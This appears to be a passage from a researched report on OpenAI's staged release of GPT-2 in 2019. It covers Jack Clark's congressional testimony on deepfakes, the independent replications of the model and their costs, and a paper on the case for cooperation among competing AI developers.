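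Researchers could still use old texts to investigate whether people misused GPT-2. They could run a detector trained on GPT-2's output over large archives of product reviews, public comments and spam from before and after each release. The detector's mistakes would matter less than on a live website, because researchers could use the older texts to measure how often it wrongly flags human writing. If a detector that is right 95% of the time flagged 5% of comments from 2018 and 6% of those from 2020, about 1.1% of the later comments would be synthetic, though researchers couldn't tell which ones. The Columbia researchers used emails from before ChatGPT in a similar way to estimate how much spam was written by AI.

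A rise in synthetic text soon after a release would support OpenAI's fear, especially if it came before other groups had published comparable models. Researchers would then need to find out whether the synthetic texts had reached or deceived more people than the human-written ones they replaced. The absence of a rise would be strong evidence against the fear for spam and fake reviews. For state propaganda, the deciding evidence would have to come from inside the operations, through leaked files, defectors or mistakes like the note that DC Weekly's operators left in their article.

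## What OpenAI told Congress about deepfakes and synthetic text

On 13 June 2019, Jack Clark testified to the House Intelligence Committee at a hearing on deepfakes. By then OpenAI had released the two smaller versions of GPT-2 but was still withholding the two larger ones. In his written statement, Clark used the model to argue that synthetic text was part of the same problem as faked video, and explained why OpenAI was releasing it in stages. But the committee's members were there to discuss video, and nobody mentioned GPT-2 by name at the hearing.

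### Why the committee held the hearing

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording that someone has created or altered with machine learning, usually to show a real person doing or saying something they never did. The word became known in late 2017 through a Reddit forum whose users put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. Many deepfakes come from two neural networks that compete with each other during training. One network produces counterfeit images or recordings, and the other is trained to identify them (Congressional Research Service, 2021). The results of each round help the first network make better fakes.

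Beavers (2019), in *House Intel to take first major deep dive into threat of 'deepfakes'*, reported that American intelligence agencies had warned in January 2019 that foreign rivals would probably use deepfakes in influence campaigns, and that members of the committee were worried about the 2020 presidential election. In late May, a video edited to make Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, seem to slur her words received millions of views. It was made with ordinary editing rather than AI, so some people called it a "cheapfake". YouTube deleted it, while Facebook labelled it false and slowed its spread. The video made the subject urgent, but the committee had probably decided to hold a hearing before it appeared. The Hill's *Intel to examine deepfake videos in hearing*, apparently an earlier report, describes a plan to hold one "in the coming months".

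The House Intelligence Committee announced the hearing as the first in the House specifically on deepfakes and other AI-generated media. Its chairman, Adam Schiff, opened by playing examples, including a journalist's cloned voice and four portraits of people who did not exist. He also raised the danger OpenAI had cited in February, that a troll farm could use text generators to flood social media with false news. In the committee's transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), no member asks a question about machine-written text.

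Clark testified with three other witnesses. David Doermann, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, had started the Media Forensics (MediFor) programme at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to detect altered images and video. Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, studied online abuse. Clint Watts, of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, studied influence operations on social media.

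### Clark's account of the problem

Clark argued that the technique behind deepfakes was too basic and too useful to restrict. A program learns the patterns in one set of examples and applies them to other material, for example to put one person's words in another's voice or to give a text a particular style or point of view. Similar methods help researchers translate speech, analyse health data and design medical devices for individual patients.

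Clark said fakes were spreading mainly because computing had become cheaper and software had become easier to use. AI researchers also tended to publish their tools, and had only begun to discuss whether they should sometimes withhold them. While preparing his statement, Clark's team found free programs online that could train a deepfake system in a web browser, and many more on GitHub, a code-sharing site. There were so many free options that the team did not examine the paid services in detail. When Representative Rick Crawford suggested at the hearing that such tools would one day be available off the shelf, Clark replied, "It already is."

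In his closing remark, he said AI was speeding up the existing problem of disinformation, not causing it. The Register took the headline of its 2019 article, *AI is not the cause, it’s an accelerant*, from this remark. He expected the problem to get worse, and wrote that society would have to treat digital media as untrustworthy unless a trusted source could vouch for it.

The other witnesses gave reasons to worry about that default. Doermann (2019), in *Statement for the Record*, wrote that democracy would be in serious danger if anyone could call a recording false and be believed until someone proved it true. Citron and her colleague Robert Chesney had named this advantage for wrongdoers the "liar's dividend". The more people know about deepfakes, the more easily a politician caught on tape can deny a genuine recording. Clark's statement included a possible example from Gabon, where people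 had grown suspicious of official video of the president. He linked this suspicion to an attempted coup. Citron still favoured educating the public, but wanted the lessons to cover false denials as well as false recordings.

### What he said about GPT-2

Clark summarised GPT-2's abilities for the committee and repeated most of the fears OpenAI had published in February, including what he called "troll-grade propaganda". In tests before the release, OpenAI's staff had found that the style of the prompt influenced the output, so a news-like prompt tended to produce something like a news article. Clark added in a footnote that OpenAI had only slight control over the output and could not reliably make it coherent.

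He also wrote that OpenAI did not know how to gather evidence systematically, or how to weigh the threat against the model's value to other scientists. He told Congress that OpenAI had chosen caution partly to start a conversation about publication norms, the motive its staff later described to Shevlane. He described staged release and partnerships as prototypes of new norms that OpenAI was trying to "evangelize".

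He wanted public funding for this work. He suggested long-term studies of how researchers in gene editing, nuclear materials and other risky fields anticipate misuse, and workshops where those researchers could meet AI researchers and officials. A few months earlier, his colleague Brundage had been doubtful about how much the AI field could learn from such comparisons.

At the hearing, Clark said briefly that OpenAI had been considering different ways to release its technology, and that this was difficult because science depends on openness. Representative Chris Stewart later asked whether the algorithms that create deepfakes should be open source, a question similar to the one OpenAI had faced in February. Doermann said they should, since adversaries would learn the methods anyway and everyone else needed tools and education. Stewart accepted this with some hesitation. Clark did not speak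 during this exchange, so the committee did not hear the two witnesses debate open release, the policy on which they most clearly differed.

### Measures for researchers, platforms and government

Clark first proposed that researchers study whether detectors could keep an advantage in the long run. Some generators improve by training against a detector, so a better detector can lead to better fakes. In the meantime, he advised platforms to combine detectors with other signals, such as whether the account posting a video behaved like an automated one. That November, OpenAI reached the same conclusion about detecting GPT-2's text.

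Clark proposed ways for social media companies to show where content came from. If someone posted a picture directly from a phone, the platform could certify that nobody had altered it first. Otherwise it could show a prominent label such as "information provenance unknown". Editing programs could log every change to an image or video. He also suggested that platforms and news organisations privately train large generators and detectors and share them with one another, much as OpenAI was sharing GPT-2 with its partners.

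These proposals suit images better than text, because a camera can record when and where it took a photograph, but no sensor can confirm that a person wrote a sentence. Certification can also do harm. Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS warned at a later House hearing that tools for tracing content could aid surveillance and stifle free speech, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript US House Hearing on Advances in Deepfake Technology*. Clark had noted in 2019 that some of his recommendations overlapped with those of WITNESS.

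He mainly asked the government to measure the technology. In his statement, he asked how good the fakes were and how well existing systems could recognise them, and answered "we don't know!" Researchers had several ways to score generated media but no common standard. He wanted the government to bring companies and universities together to agree on one, and to employ its own specialists to track progress. He raised the idea twice more under questioning, saying that the relevant research was public and that officials could compile the figures themselves. Measurement and forecasting had also been one of the three main subjects of his April 2018 testimony.

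The rest of his advice to government was conventional. He recommended more money for programmes such as MediFor, competitions for tools against fake media, and public education, for which he cited a free online course from Finland. He also asked AI researchers and others for suggestions and received 25 replies. Respondents commonly said that regulating basic AI research would be unproductive and that developers should explore watermarks, hidden marks that identify a tool's output.

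Clark thought large-scale regulation might eventually become necessary, but none of his 2019 proposals would have placed a legal duty on AI developers. This suited OpenAI as an AI developer, and it also followed from his argument that the tools were already everywhere and that it is often easier to control what surrounds a technology than the technology itself. For example, he suggested countering phone fraud that uses synthetic voices by making it harder for criminals to fake the number they call from.

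### Disagreement over law and liability

Citron wanted legal change sooner. She told the committee about Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist whose face someone had put into a pornographic video. The video spread to phones across India, strangers sent Ayyub rape threats, and she withdrew from the internet for months. In the United States, someone in her position could sue for defamation or emotional distress, but would first have to identify the maker, who might be abroad, and then pay for the case.

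The victim could not usually sue the platform, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects websites from liability for what their users post. Citron (2019), in *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record*, proposed that Congress limit this protection to platforms with reasonable moderation practices. She did not think the constitutional right to free speech ruled out new laws. The Supreme Court decided in 2012 that a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false, but all the justices accepted that government can regulate some false statements that cause harm.

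Representative Peter Welch asked whether the law should treat platforms as publishers. Clark saw "a whack-a-mole issue", because people quickly build new platforms to escape the rules on existing ones. He preferred to authenticate content and users, and to hold users responsible for some of what they posted. When Welch asked who would be liable if a fake video ruined a company's stock market launch, Clark deferred "to the lawyer". Citron said the video's maker would be liable, as long as the platform had acted reasonably.

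She thought platforms should have removed the Pelosi video. Representative Jim Himes said this position alarmed him because it might threaten political satire. Techdirt's *Congress Now Creating A Moral Panic Around Deepfakes* objected to her proposal, arguing that nobody could define reasonable moderation in law without violating free speech and that there was no evidence yet of significant long-term harm from deepfakes.

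Her approach also requires an identifiable victim, such as Ayyub. It could help someone whose writing style a criminal imitated with GPT-2, but it wouldn't help against a thousand invented comments in favour of a policy, because they defame nobody. Clark's suggestion that platforms look for suspicious accounts is more useful against that kind of campaign.

Doermann and Watts concentrated on speed. Doermann could check a single video in 15 or 20 minutes with the right equipment, but no system could check everything people uploaded. He wanted platforms to test material before it spread and to attach warnings. In *The National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and “Deepfakes”*, Watts (2019) asked the Defense and State Departments to prepare responses to fakes that might provoke violence against Americans abroad. He also wanted Congress to forbid American officials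 from making or distributing fakes. At the hearing he added that sanctions on individual propagandists might discourage talented people from working for hostile governments.

### What Congress enacted

Thirteen days after the hearing, Schiff introduced the annual intelligence bill, *H. R. 3494* (2019), which included a prize competition for work on deepfakes. Clark had suggested government-backed competitions, but the timing shows only that the idea was circulating in the committee, not that it came from him. The annual defence act, which became law that December, also included a deepfake competition. WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019) describes the act as the first federal statute with provisions on deepfakes. The act allowed the Director of National Intelligence to award up to $5 million in total for tools that automatically detect machine-manipulated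 media. It also required a report to Congress on how foreign powers might use deepfakes as weapons, according to Biometric Update's *US defense bill requires comprehensive deepfake weaponization countermeasures initiative*.

Congress passed two further measures within about a year. The defence act for 2021 ordered a Defense Department study. The *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020), signed on 23 December 2020, directed the National Science Foundation to support research on deepfakes and gave a related task to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement. This act most closely matches Clark's proposals for research funding and common standards. It is named after the paired networks behind many deepfakes. GPT-2 does not use that method, but the act also covers "comparable techniques".

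Clark's call for more DARPA funding for detection had less visible effect. MediFor received $17.5 million in the 2019 financial year and $5.3 million in 2020 as it neared completion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2020). Its successor, Semantic Forensics, apparently received $9.7 million in 2020, with $17.6 million planned for 2021. The combined budget therefore fell to $15 million in 2020 and was due to return to roughly its 2019 level the following year.

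Congress turned from research to penalties with the Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic ones made with AI, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. It is closer to Citron's advice than to Clark's, since it punishes a specific harm and gives platforms a legal duty. It applies only to images, so it does not cover the false news, fake comments and spam that OpenAI had feared people would produce with GPT-2.

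## Whether others would release first: replication and restraint in 2019

OpenAI's delay could prevent misuse only while nobody else published a comparable model. In February 2019, Zachary Lipton expected that dozens of laboratories could build one within a month or two. An assistant professor at New York University told reporters that one person with enough computing power could do it just as quickly. By the end of September, three other groups had published models as large as the full GPT-2, and several companies had trained one without releasing it.

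Shevlane explains that replicating GPT-2 required code, data and computing power. OpenAI had published part of the code and described much of the rest, and anyone could collect the training text again from public web pages, so computing power was the main obstacle. The structure of the field also made it hard to agree on a delay. In 2020 a single AI conference, ICML, accepted more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations. Over half the papers came only from universities, which have little power to stop a researcher from publishing.

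| Model | Developer | Parameters | Announced in 2019 | Weights public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.56 billion | February | November |
| Grover | University of Washington, Allen Institute for AI | 1.5 billion | May | September |
| Leahy's copy | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich | 1.5 billion | June | Withheld |
| Megatron | NVIDIA | 8.3 billion | August | Withheld |
| OpenGPT-2 | Two students at Brown University | 1.5 billion | August | August |
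| CTRL | Salesforce | 1.63 billion | September | September |

### Grover

Rowan Zellers's group started work on Grover, a model that generates and detects fake news, in April 2019 and published the paper in late May. The project took about as long as Lipton had predicted, though it began two months after OpenAI's announcement. The group used GPT-2's design and trained the model on 120 gigabytes of news articles, with their headlines, dates, authors and web domains. A user could specify these details and get an article to match. Zellers told Shevlane that Grover needed fewer attempts than GPT-2 to produce something realistic.

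The group published its training code, which OpenAI had withheld, along with the smaller generators and the detectors of every size. It gave the largest generator only to researchers who emailed Zellers. He searched for their names on Google, and said it helped to have a real-looking name and perhaps a university address. Shevlane considers this process very insecure. He also asks whether an attacker could have recovered the generator from the published detector, which was adapted from it.

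In its August post, OpenAI said Grover's group had "explicitly adopted" a similar staged release. Zellers's reasons were quite different from OpenAI's. He thought the detectors gave enough protection and that nobody needed to worry about the model. But he had heard that some language researchers considered such models dangerous, and he told Shevlane that releasing the largest one immediately might "rub people the wrong way". His group did not contact OpenAI before publishing. In September it released the largest generator too, because it thought this would do little harm now that other large models were public.

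### Leahy's copy and why he withheld it

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had already released a model slightly larger than OpenAI's 345-million-parameter version. In his technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Leahy estimates that he spent about 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May, and 600 to 800 euros of his own money. He had never used a transformer or Google's AI chips before. Google lent him the chips for free, and he later valued the computing at around $43,000.

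Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI's published code was "basically 80% of what you need". He considered himself a hacker, distrusted authority, and at first assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. The announcement made GPT-2 seem magical and forbidden to him. He thought this might discourage established researchers from copying it, but it made the project more attractive to someone like him.

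Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published his post, and by the next day he was on a video call with Jack Clark and some of the researchers behind GPT-2. Clark told him more about possible misuse than OpenAI had published, and described Russia's disinformation on social media during its annexation of Crimea. After the call, Leahy thought better of OpenAI and was somewhat more worried about misuse, but he was still inclined to publish.

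Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organization that studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris conceded that releasing the model would probably do little direct harm. He was concerned about how laboratories would behave when they had far more powerful systems. They would need time to make those systems safe, and would be less likely to take it if the field expected everyone to publish immediately. He saw OpenAI's delay as an early step towards a more patient norm, and thought Leahy would help undermine that norm by releasing his model.

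This changed Leahy's mind immediately. He did not want to become the "famous case" of the first person to break such a norm. He told Shevlane that the existing rule was "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and that he had been part of the problem.

Leahy was unusually receptive to the argument because he already admired the institute's work and took its worries about future AI seriously. Someone who did not share those worries would have had little reason to accept it. Still, the appeal to precedent persuaded him, even though he had no employer to restrain him and a detailed warning about GPT-2 itself had already failed.

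His decision had little effect on the supply of large language models, because his copy was much worse than he had believed. In an *Addendum* to his posts, Leahy reports test results that he obtained with OpenAI's help. On the LAMBADA benchmark, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6 and Leahy's model 109.5. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. He had mixed training data with test data when he first evaluated his model, and he now doubted that it wrote even as well as OpenAI's smallest model. But he believed that he had found the faults and could easily fix them, and that someone could save a good deal of computing by starting from his weights, so he stopped improving the model and kept it private.

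### OpenGPT-2 and CTRL

When OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter model on 20 August, the first lesson it drew from the previous six months was that "Coordination is difficult, but possible." As evidence, OpenAI noted that nobody had yet published a language model of GPT-2's full size, although it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language models, published their replication of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they adapted the code released with Grover and rebuilt OpenAI's dataset from links on Reddit. They wanted to show that delaying the release gave little security, since many others could also replicate the model, and argued that researchers needed such models to counter machine-written text. On standard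 tests of word prediction, their model generally did slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the version OpenAI had just released.

OpenAI may have missed a chance to talk to Gokaslan and Cohen. The two students had repeatedly emailed technical questions to the researchers who built GPT-2 and received no reply. They never spoke to the policy team, whose staff Leahy had reached within a day. Clark or Shlegeris might still have failed to persuade them, particularly as the students objected to the policy itself.

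In September, Salesforce published CTRL, which Keskar, McCann and colleagues called the largest publicly released language model to date (*CTRL*, 2019). It had slightly more parameters than GPT-2, but about a fifth of them only represented its vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens, so the higher count does not mean it was more capable. CTRL's main advantage was that users could steer it. The researchers labelled each training text with its source, so a user could ask for text in the style of a product review or a particular Reddit forum. They also trained it on web pages with the address at the top. Given an invented CNN address about a film star, the model wrote a celebrity interview or a political story depending on the section named in the address.

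Some critics had considered GPT-2 unsuited to malicious use because it was hard to control. By that argument, CTRL, which was easier to control, was more useful to a propagandist than the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI was still withholding.

Keskar and colleagues released CTRL mainly in the name of openness and replicability. They also cited historical evidence that scientists' voluntary moratoriums had failed to control technologies with both good and bad uses. They had imagined possible misuses beforehand, and they attached a code of conduct that they admitted had no legal force. They also asked users to email the team about how they were using the model. Salesforce added in *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* that it had consulted outside members of its ethics council, and compared CTRL to the tools that security researchers share to guard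 against attacks. The company did not contact OpenAI's policy team before the release.

### Google's free computing

Grover, Leahy's copy, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL all ran on Google's cloud service. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, which compete with NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs). Programmers have to adapt the code for a very large model to the chips it will run on, so researchers who build on a model trained on TPUs find it easier to keep using TPUs. Companies that do so have to pay to use them.

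Leahy and the Brown students got free computing from the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a Google programme for researchers and start-ups. Leahy had nearly given up when its staff wrote to ask what he thought of the chips. He sent detailed comments and mentioned that he would need a far larger cluster to finish replicating GPT-2. They offered him one in an email, and he told Shevlane that he almost fell off his chair when he read it.

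Gokaslan called GPT-2 "really good marketing" for Google's TPUs, because for a while it was much easier to train such a model on them than on anything else. He also recalled that Google's staff asked him and Cohen to release their model quietly, having seen how much attention Leahy received and not wanting headlines about Google giving out dangerous computing power. The students' post thanks Google for the computing but says this was "in no way an endorsement" of their views.

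NVIDIA then published the code for Megatron, which splits the training of a very large model across many GPUs. Gokaslan thought that a high school student with enough money could use it to train a model like GPT-2. NVIDIA's own model had more than five times as many parameters as GPT-2, but the company did not release the weights. "Robin", of OpenAI's policy team, told Shevlane that the reason was NVIDIA's business, since a company that sells chips gains more when other people train large models than when it gives them a finished one.

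OpenAI could hope to persuade other laboratories by appealing to shared safety concerns. It had less to offer chip companies, which wanted as many people as possible to train large models on their products.

### The cost of a copy

Estimates of what it cost to train a model like GPT-2 in 2019 differ by a factor of more than 50, mainly because they include different things.

| Project | Cost | What the figure covers |
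|---|---|---|
| OpenGPT-2, whole project | $500,000 | Value of the donated computing for ten models |
| OpenGPT-2, one model | About $50,000 | One training run at cloud prices |
| Leahy's copy | About $43,000 | Value of the donated computing |
| Grover | $35,000 | $25,000 for two weeks of training, $10,000 to collect the data |
| Gokaslan's minimum | Under $10,000 | One run on slower equipment for over a month, with no experiments |

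The Brown students first gave the cost as $500,000, but soon removed the figure as misleading after a reader asked sarcastically who had that much money lying around. They had trained ten models with small variations, and the first was the best. Gokaslan concluded that staged release did not suit GPT-2 because the model was too cheap to copy.

The estimate of under $10,000 assumes that the first attempt works. Leahy had at least as much computing power as OpenAI and followed its paper closely, but differences in his training setup ruined the result. Jeremy Howard's estimate of $100,000, which allowed for trial and error, is therefore more realistic for someone starting in February 2019. After May, someone replicating GPT-2 could use Grover's tested code and avoid many of the mistakes, so the cost of a successful replication probably fell during the staged release.

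AVID (2023), a public database of weaknesses in AI systems, treats the Brown copy as proof that a bad actor with enough skill and computing resources could have replicated GPT-2. The condition about resources is important because a spammer could not have counted on $50,000 of free computing, although Leahy found that Google asked for no formal qualifications.

### Who held back, and why

Hugging Face, then a conversational AI start-up, normally shared its work freely. It trained its own version of GPT-2 but announced in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane that publishing would have been unfair because the company had borrowed so much from OpenAI, and that the company expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway.

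AI21, an Israeli company, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator in August. It thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news compared with the benefits of better writing tools, and it doubted anyone could suppress the technology. But it followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had "thought hard about these issues". NVIDIA withheld Megatron's weights to avoid bad publicity, according to "Cameron", the senior OpenAI employee. In June, researchers at Facebook and Harvard also withheld a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained to study how to detect synthetic text.

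The companies said they held back out of politeness or to protect their reputations, and Hugging Face also expected a short wait. None cited a belief that the model was dangerous. This is encouraging for people who defended the delay as a precedent, because it shows that a laboratory can influence others who disagree with its assessment of the risk. But restraint based on courtesy is easier when it lasts only a few months and the withheld model earns no money, and it might not hold if the wait were longer or the product were worth millions.

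Companies can also follow such a norm more easily than universities. Many review papers before publication and can block them, and they employ lawyers, press officers and sometimes policy staff who worry about the consequences. Cameron was in touch with such people at other laboratories, including Microsoft. He believed that OpenAI had publicized the dangers enough to change how the press would treat the next company to release a language model.

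Some large companies continued to withhold models after OpenAI released GPT-2 in full. In early 2020 Google withheld a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot, citing concerns about safety and bias, and Microsoft announced a 17-billion-parameter model without releasing its weights. Cameron attributed Microsoft's decision to the risks of text generation. He had a stake in believing that OpenAI's example had influenced others, and Shevlane could not interview the researchers who built these models. The companies may also have had commercial reasons for withholding them.

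CTRL is the clearest exception to the pattern, because Salesforce had the same kind of internal controls and used them to approve a release. Once one group publishes, the others have less reason to wait, so a shared delay lasts only until the first group decides to release. Grover's developers cited the other public models when they released their largest generator, and Cameron admitted that the copies contributed to OpenAI's decision in November.

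### How long the delay lasted

Shevlane calls the staged release "a partial success". He estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. Four months roughly matches the wait for Grover, which such a person could perhaps have obtained by email from late May, and seven months matches the wait for CTRL. Anyone could download OpenGPT-2 without asking from 22 August, 189 days (just over six months) after OpenAI's announcement.

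OpenAI withheld its own full model for another 75 days after that, though this could prevent very little. In November, Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because "motivated actors can still replicate results" from what OpenAI had already published.

Lipton was therefore roughly right about how quickly a competent group could build such a model, but the field took three times as long to publish one, partly because some people started late and partly because others held back. The public also had access to smaller versions during those six months. OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter model in May and the 774-million-parameter model two days before OpenGPT-2 appeared. Readers found the 774-million-parameter model's stories almost as credible as the full model's.

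The staged release delayed an attacker who could train a large model only for as long as the training took. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and others may have done so without telling OpenAI.

### Whether the publicity brought the copies sooner

OpenAI may have shortened its delay by publicising the danger. Leahy was drawn to GPT-2 partly because OpenAI had made it forbidden. Gokaslan and Cohen copied it because OpenAI had withheld the weights. Even Zellers and colleagues credited OpenAI's staged release with drawing attention to machine-written disinformation.

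Judging by CTRL, the publicity shortened the delay by weeks rather than months. Keskar and colleagues were building on GPT-2's results and wanted a model that people could control, which would have been an attractive project without any warning about misuse. If the Brown students had never started, CTRL would probably still have appeared in September, a few weeks after their release. However, the two projects were not fully independent, since both collected training text with versions of a public program written to re-create OpenAI's withheld dataset.

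The technical paper and code probably helped people copy GPT-2 more than the headlines did. If OpenAI had published neither, others would have had to discover that a model of this size, trained on this kind of text, would write so well. Google's work on Transformer-XL suggests that someone would have discovered this, but it doesn't show how soon.

Much of the missing evidence is private. Google's records of applications for free computing would show how many people wanted to copy GPT-2, and whether that number jumped after the February headlines. The groups that spoke to OpenAI in confidence could say when they finished training and whether they would have published without its example. If several had working models by April and held them back because of that example, OpenAI's restraint gained the public a few months. If they finished in August or never intended to publish, it gained much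 less.

Researchers could also examine other models from 2019 and 2020 whose developers described them but withheld the weights and issued no public warning. They could measure how long it took someone else to publish an equivalent of each, allowing for differences in training cost. If copies of GPT-2 appeared much faster than copies of these models, OpenAI's publicity probably worked against its delayed release.

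## Why competing developers may neglect safety: the team's research on cooperation

While OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, its policy team was studying why rival developers struggle to show restraint collectively. In July 2019 the team published *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), which argued that competition can lead AI companies to spend less on safety than they would like, and that they may have to cooperate to avoid this.

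The paper covers AI in general, from facial recognition to self-driving cars. Brundage had told 80,000 Hours in February that people worried about present-day AI and people worried about far more powerful systems faced problems with the same structure, probably involving the same companies.

### What normally makes companies careful

Most companies have commercial and legal reasons to make safe products. Customers pay less for products they know to be dangerous, injured people sue, and regulators can impose fines. In economic theory, if markets work well and everyone knows how dangerous each product is, companies spend as much on safety as society would want.

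Askell and colleagues thought these pressures were weaker for AI. Buyers cannot easily judge whether a complex program is safe, and waiting to see which systems fail is a poor method if a failure might be catastrophic. Developers may not know whether their own systems are safe either, because neural networks are hard to interpret, and an overconfident company will neglect safety without meaning to.

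Much of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. If a court uses a biased program to assess defendants before trial, the bias harms the defendants rather than the court. The paper also gives the example of a loss of trust in online sources, which was one of the fears about GPT-2. This harm is spread so widely that a court could hardly hold one developer responsible for it. And since a company cannot pay out more than it has, it has little extra financial incentive to prevent a disaster ten times worse than one that would bankrupt it.

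Regulation could fill these gaps, but little existed for AI in 2019. Officials would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and companies could move to a more lenient country.

Care also takes time, and a slower company loses out if the first to market wins the customers and the best staff. If one company cuts its testing to move faster, its rivals become more likely to finish behind it, so they cut their testing too. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous products. Drug companies also gain from being first, but Askell and colleagues argued that they do not race to the bottom in this way because regulation, lawsuits and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. On this account, competition is dangerous mainly where the penalties for carelessness are weak.

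The argument assumes that being first benefits a developer greatly. Askell and colleagues admitted that it may not, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They described the paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios and offered no prediction.

### The two-developer game

Such a race is a collective action problem. Everyone would be better off if all the companies cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest not to. In the paper, cooperating means keeping investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, and a company that does so can still compete in every other way.

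Askell and colleagues set this out as a game between two developers, each of which either takes care or does not. A developer's payoff is *a* if both take care, *b* if it alone takes care, *c* if it alone is careless, and *d* if neither takes care. If *p* is the chance it gives to its rival taking care, then care is the better choice when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

The paper has no numbers, so the ones below are only an illustration.

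| | Rival takes care | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes care | 4 each | 0 for the developer, 3 for the rival |
| Developer is careless | 3 for the developer, 0 for the rival | 2 each |

If p is the probability that the rival is careful, these payoffs give a careful developer 4p on average and a careless one 3p + 2(1 − p). Being careful is better only if p is above two thirds. A developer that thinks its rival has a 60% chance of being careful will therefore be careless, although it would prefer both to be careful. If its rival reasons the same way, each gets 2 instead of 4.

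The paper names five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is high trust, or a higher *p*. In the illustration, a developer whose confidence that its rival will cooperate rises from 60% to 70% crosses the threshold of two thirds. The other four factors change the payoffs, which lowers the threshold itself.

| Factor | Payoff that changes | Threshold after a change of 1 | Threshold after a change of 2 |
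|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both careful: up from 4 | 50% | 40% |
| Low exposure | Careful alone: up from 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Low advantage | Careless alone: down from 3 | 50% | 40% |
| Shared downside | Both careless: down from 2 | 50% | 0% |

The effect of a two-point change depends on which payoff changes, though a one-point change has the same effect on any of them. A developer needs hardly any trust in its competitor once being the only careful one leaves it no worse off than if both were careless. Protecting careful companies from loss may therefore achieve more than increasing the reward for mutual care, if the two cost about the same.

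If the lone careless developer gets 5 instead of 3, even complete trust in the rival doesn't help, because each developer does better by being careless whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and solving it requires changing the payoffs, for example with fines. Askell and colleagues expected close competition to push companies toward this situation, because a small gain in speed can then decide who leads. As one response, they cited a promise in OpenAI's Charter. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping.

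Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, so they can build trust and retaliate against a rival that breaks it. This makes cooperation easier than in a game played once, though less so if AI advances so fast that few rounds remain. The paper also lists ways in which its model is too simple: companies can be more or less careful, they may neglect safety without deciding to, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company has kept a vague promise.

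### What the paper recommended

*Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI's summary of the paper, presented four strategies "that can be used today". The paper was more cautious and said detailed long-term prescriptions would be premature.

- **Correct mistaken beliefs.** Companies may underrate the risks or think their interests conflict more than they do. Public statements of shared concern help each company to know what the others think.
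- **Work together on research.** Rivals could share safety results and test data, or develop defences against synthetic media together.
- **Open development to scrutiny.** Companies could explain their release decisions, admit visitors or pay people to find faults. Opening up in small steps limits what a company loses if its rival does not reciprocate.
- **Reward high standards.** Governments, customers and donors could offer praise, money or early access to new computing equipment, and the law could punish carelessness.

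Askell and colleagues suggested that the staged releases of GPT-2 and Grover might make joint research less risky, by showing how groups could share a sensitive model.

Their examples from other industries suggest that the first three strategies need the support of the fourth. The American chemical industry regulates itself through a programme called Responsible Care, and nuclear power companies inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The paper reports that the nuclear scheme has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties. The team's 2020 report examined how outsiders could check an AI developer's promises.

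### Whether competitors may lawfully agree to be careful

Antitrust law protects customers from companies that agree not to compete. Askell and colleagues said only that joint research must comply with it. An appendix to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) gives more detail on American law, which bans some agreements outright, such as those that fix prices or limit output, and allows others that benefit consumers.

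The appendix discusses a Supreme Court case that poses a problem for the 2019 paper. An association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. Askell and colleagues similarly argued that competition can make AI products unsafe, though they wanted companies to agree on minimum standards rather than prices.

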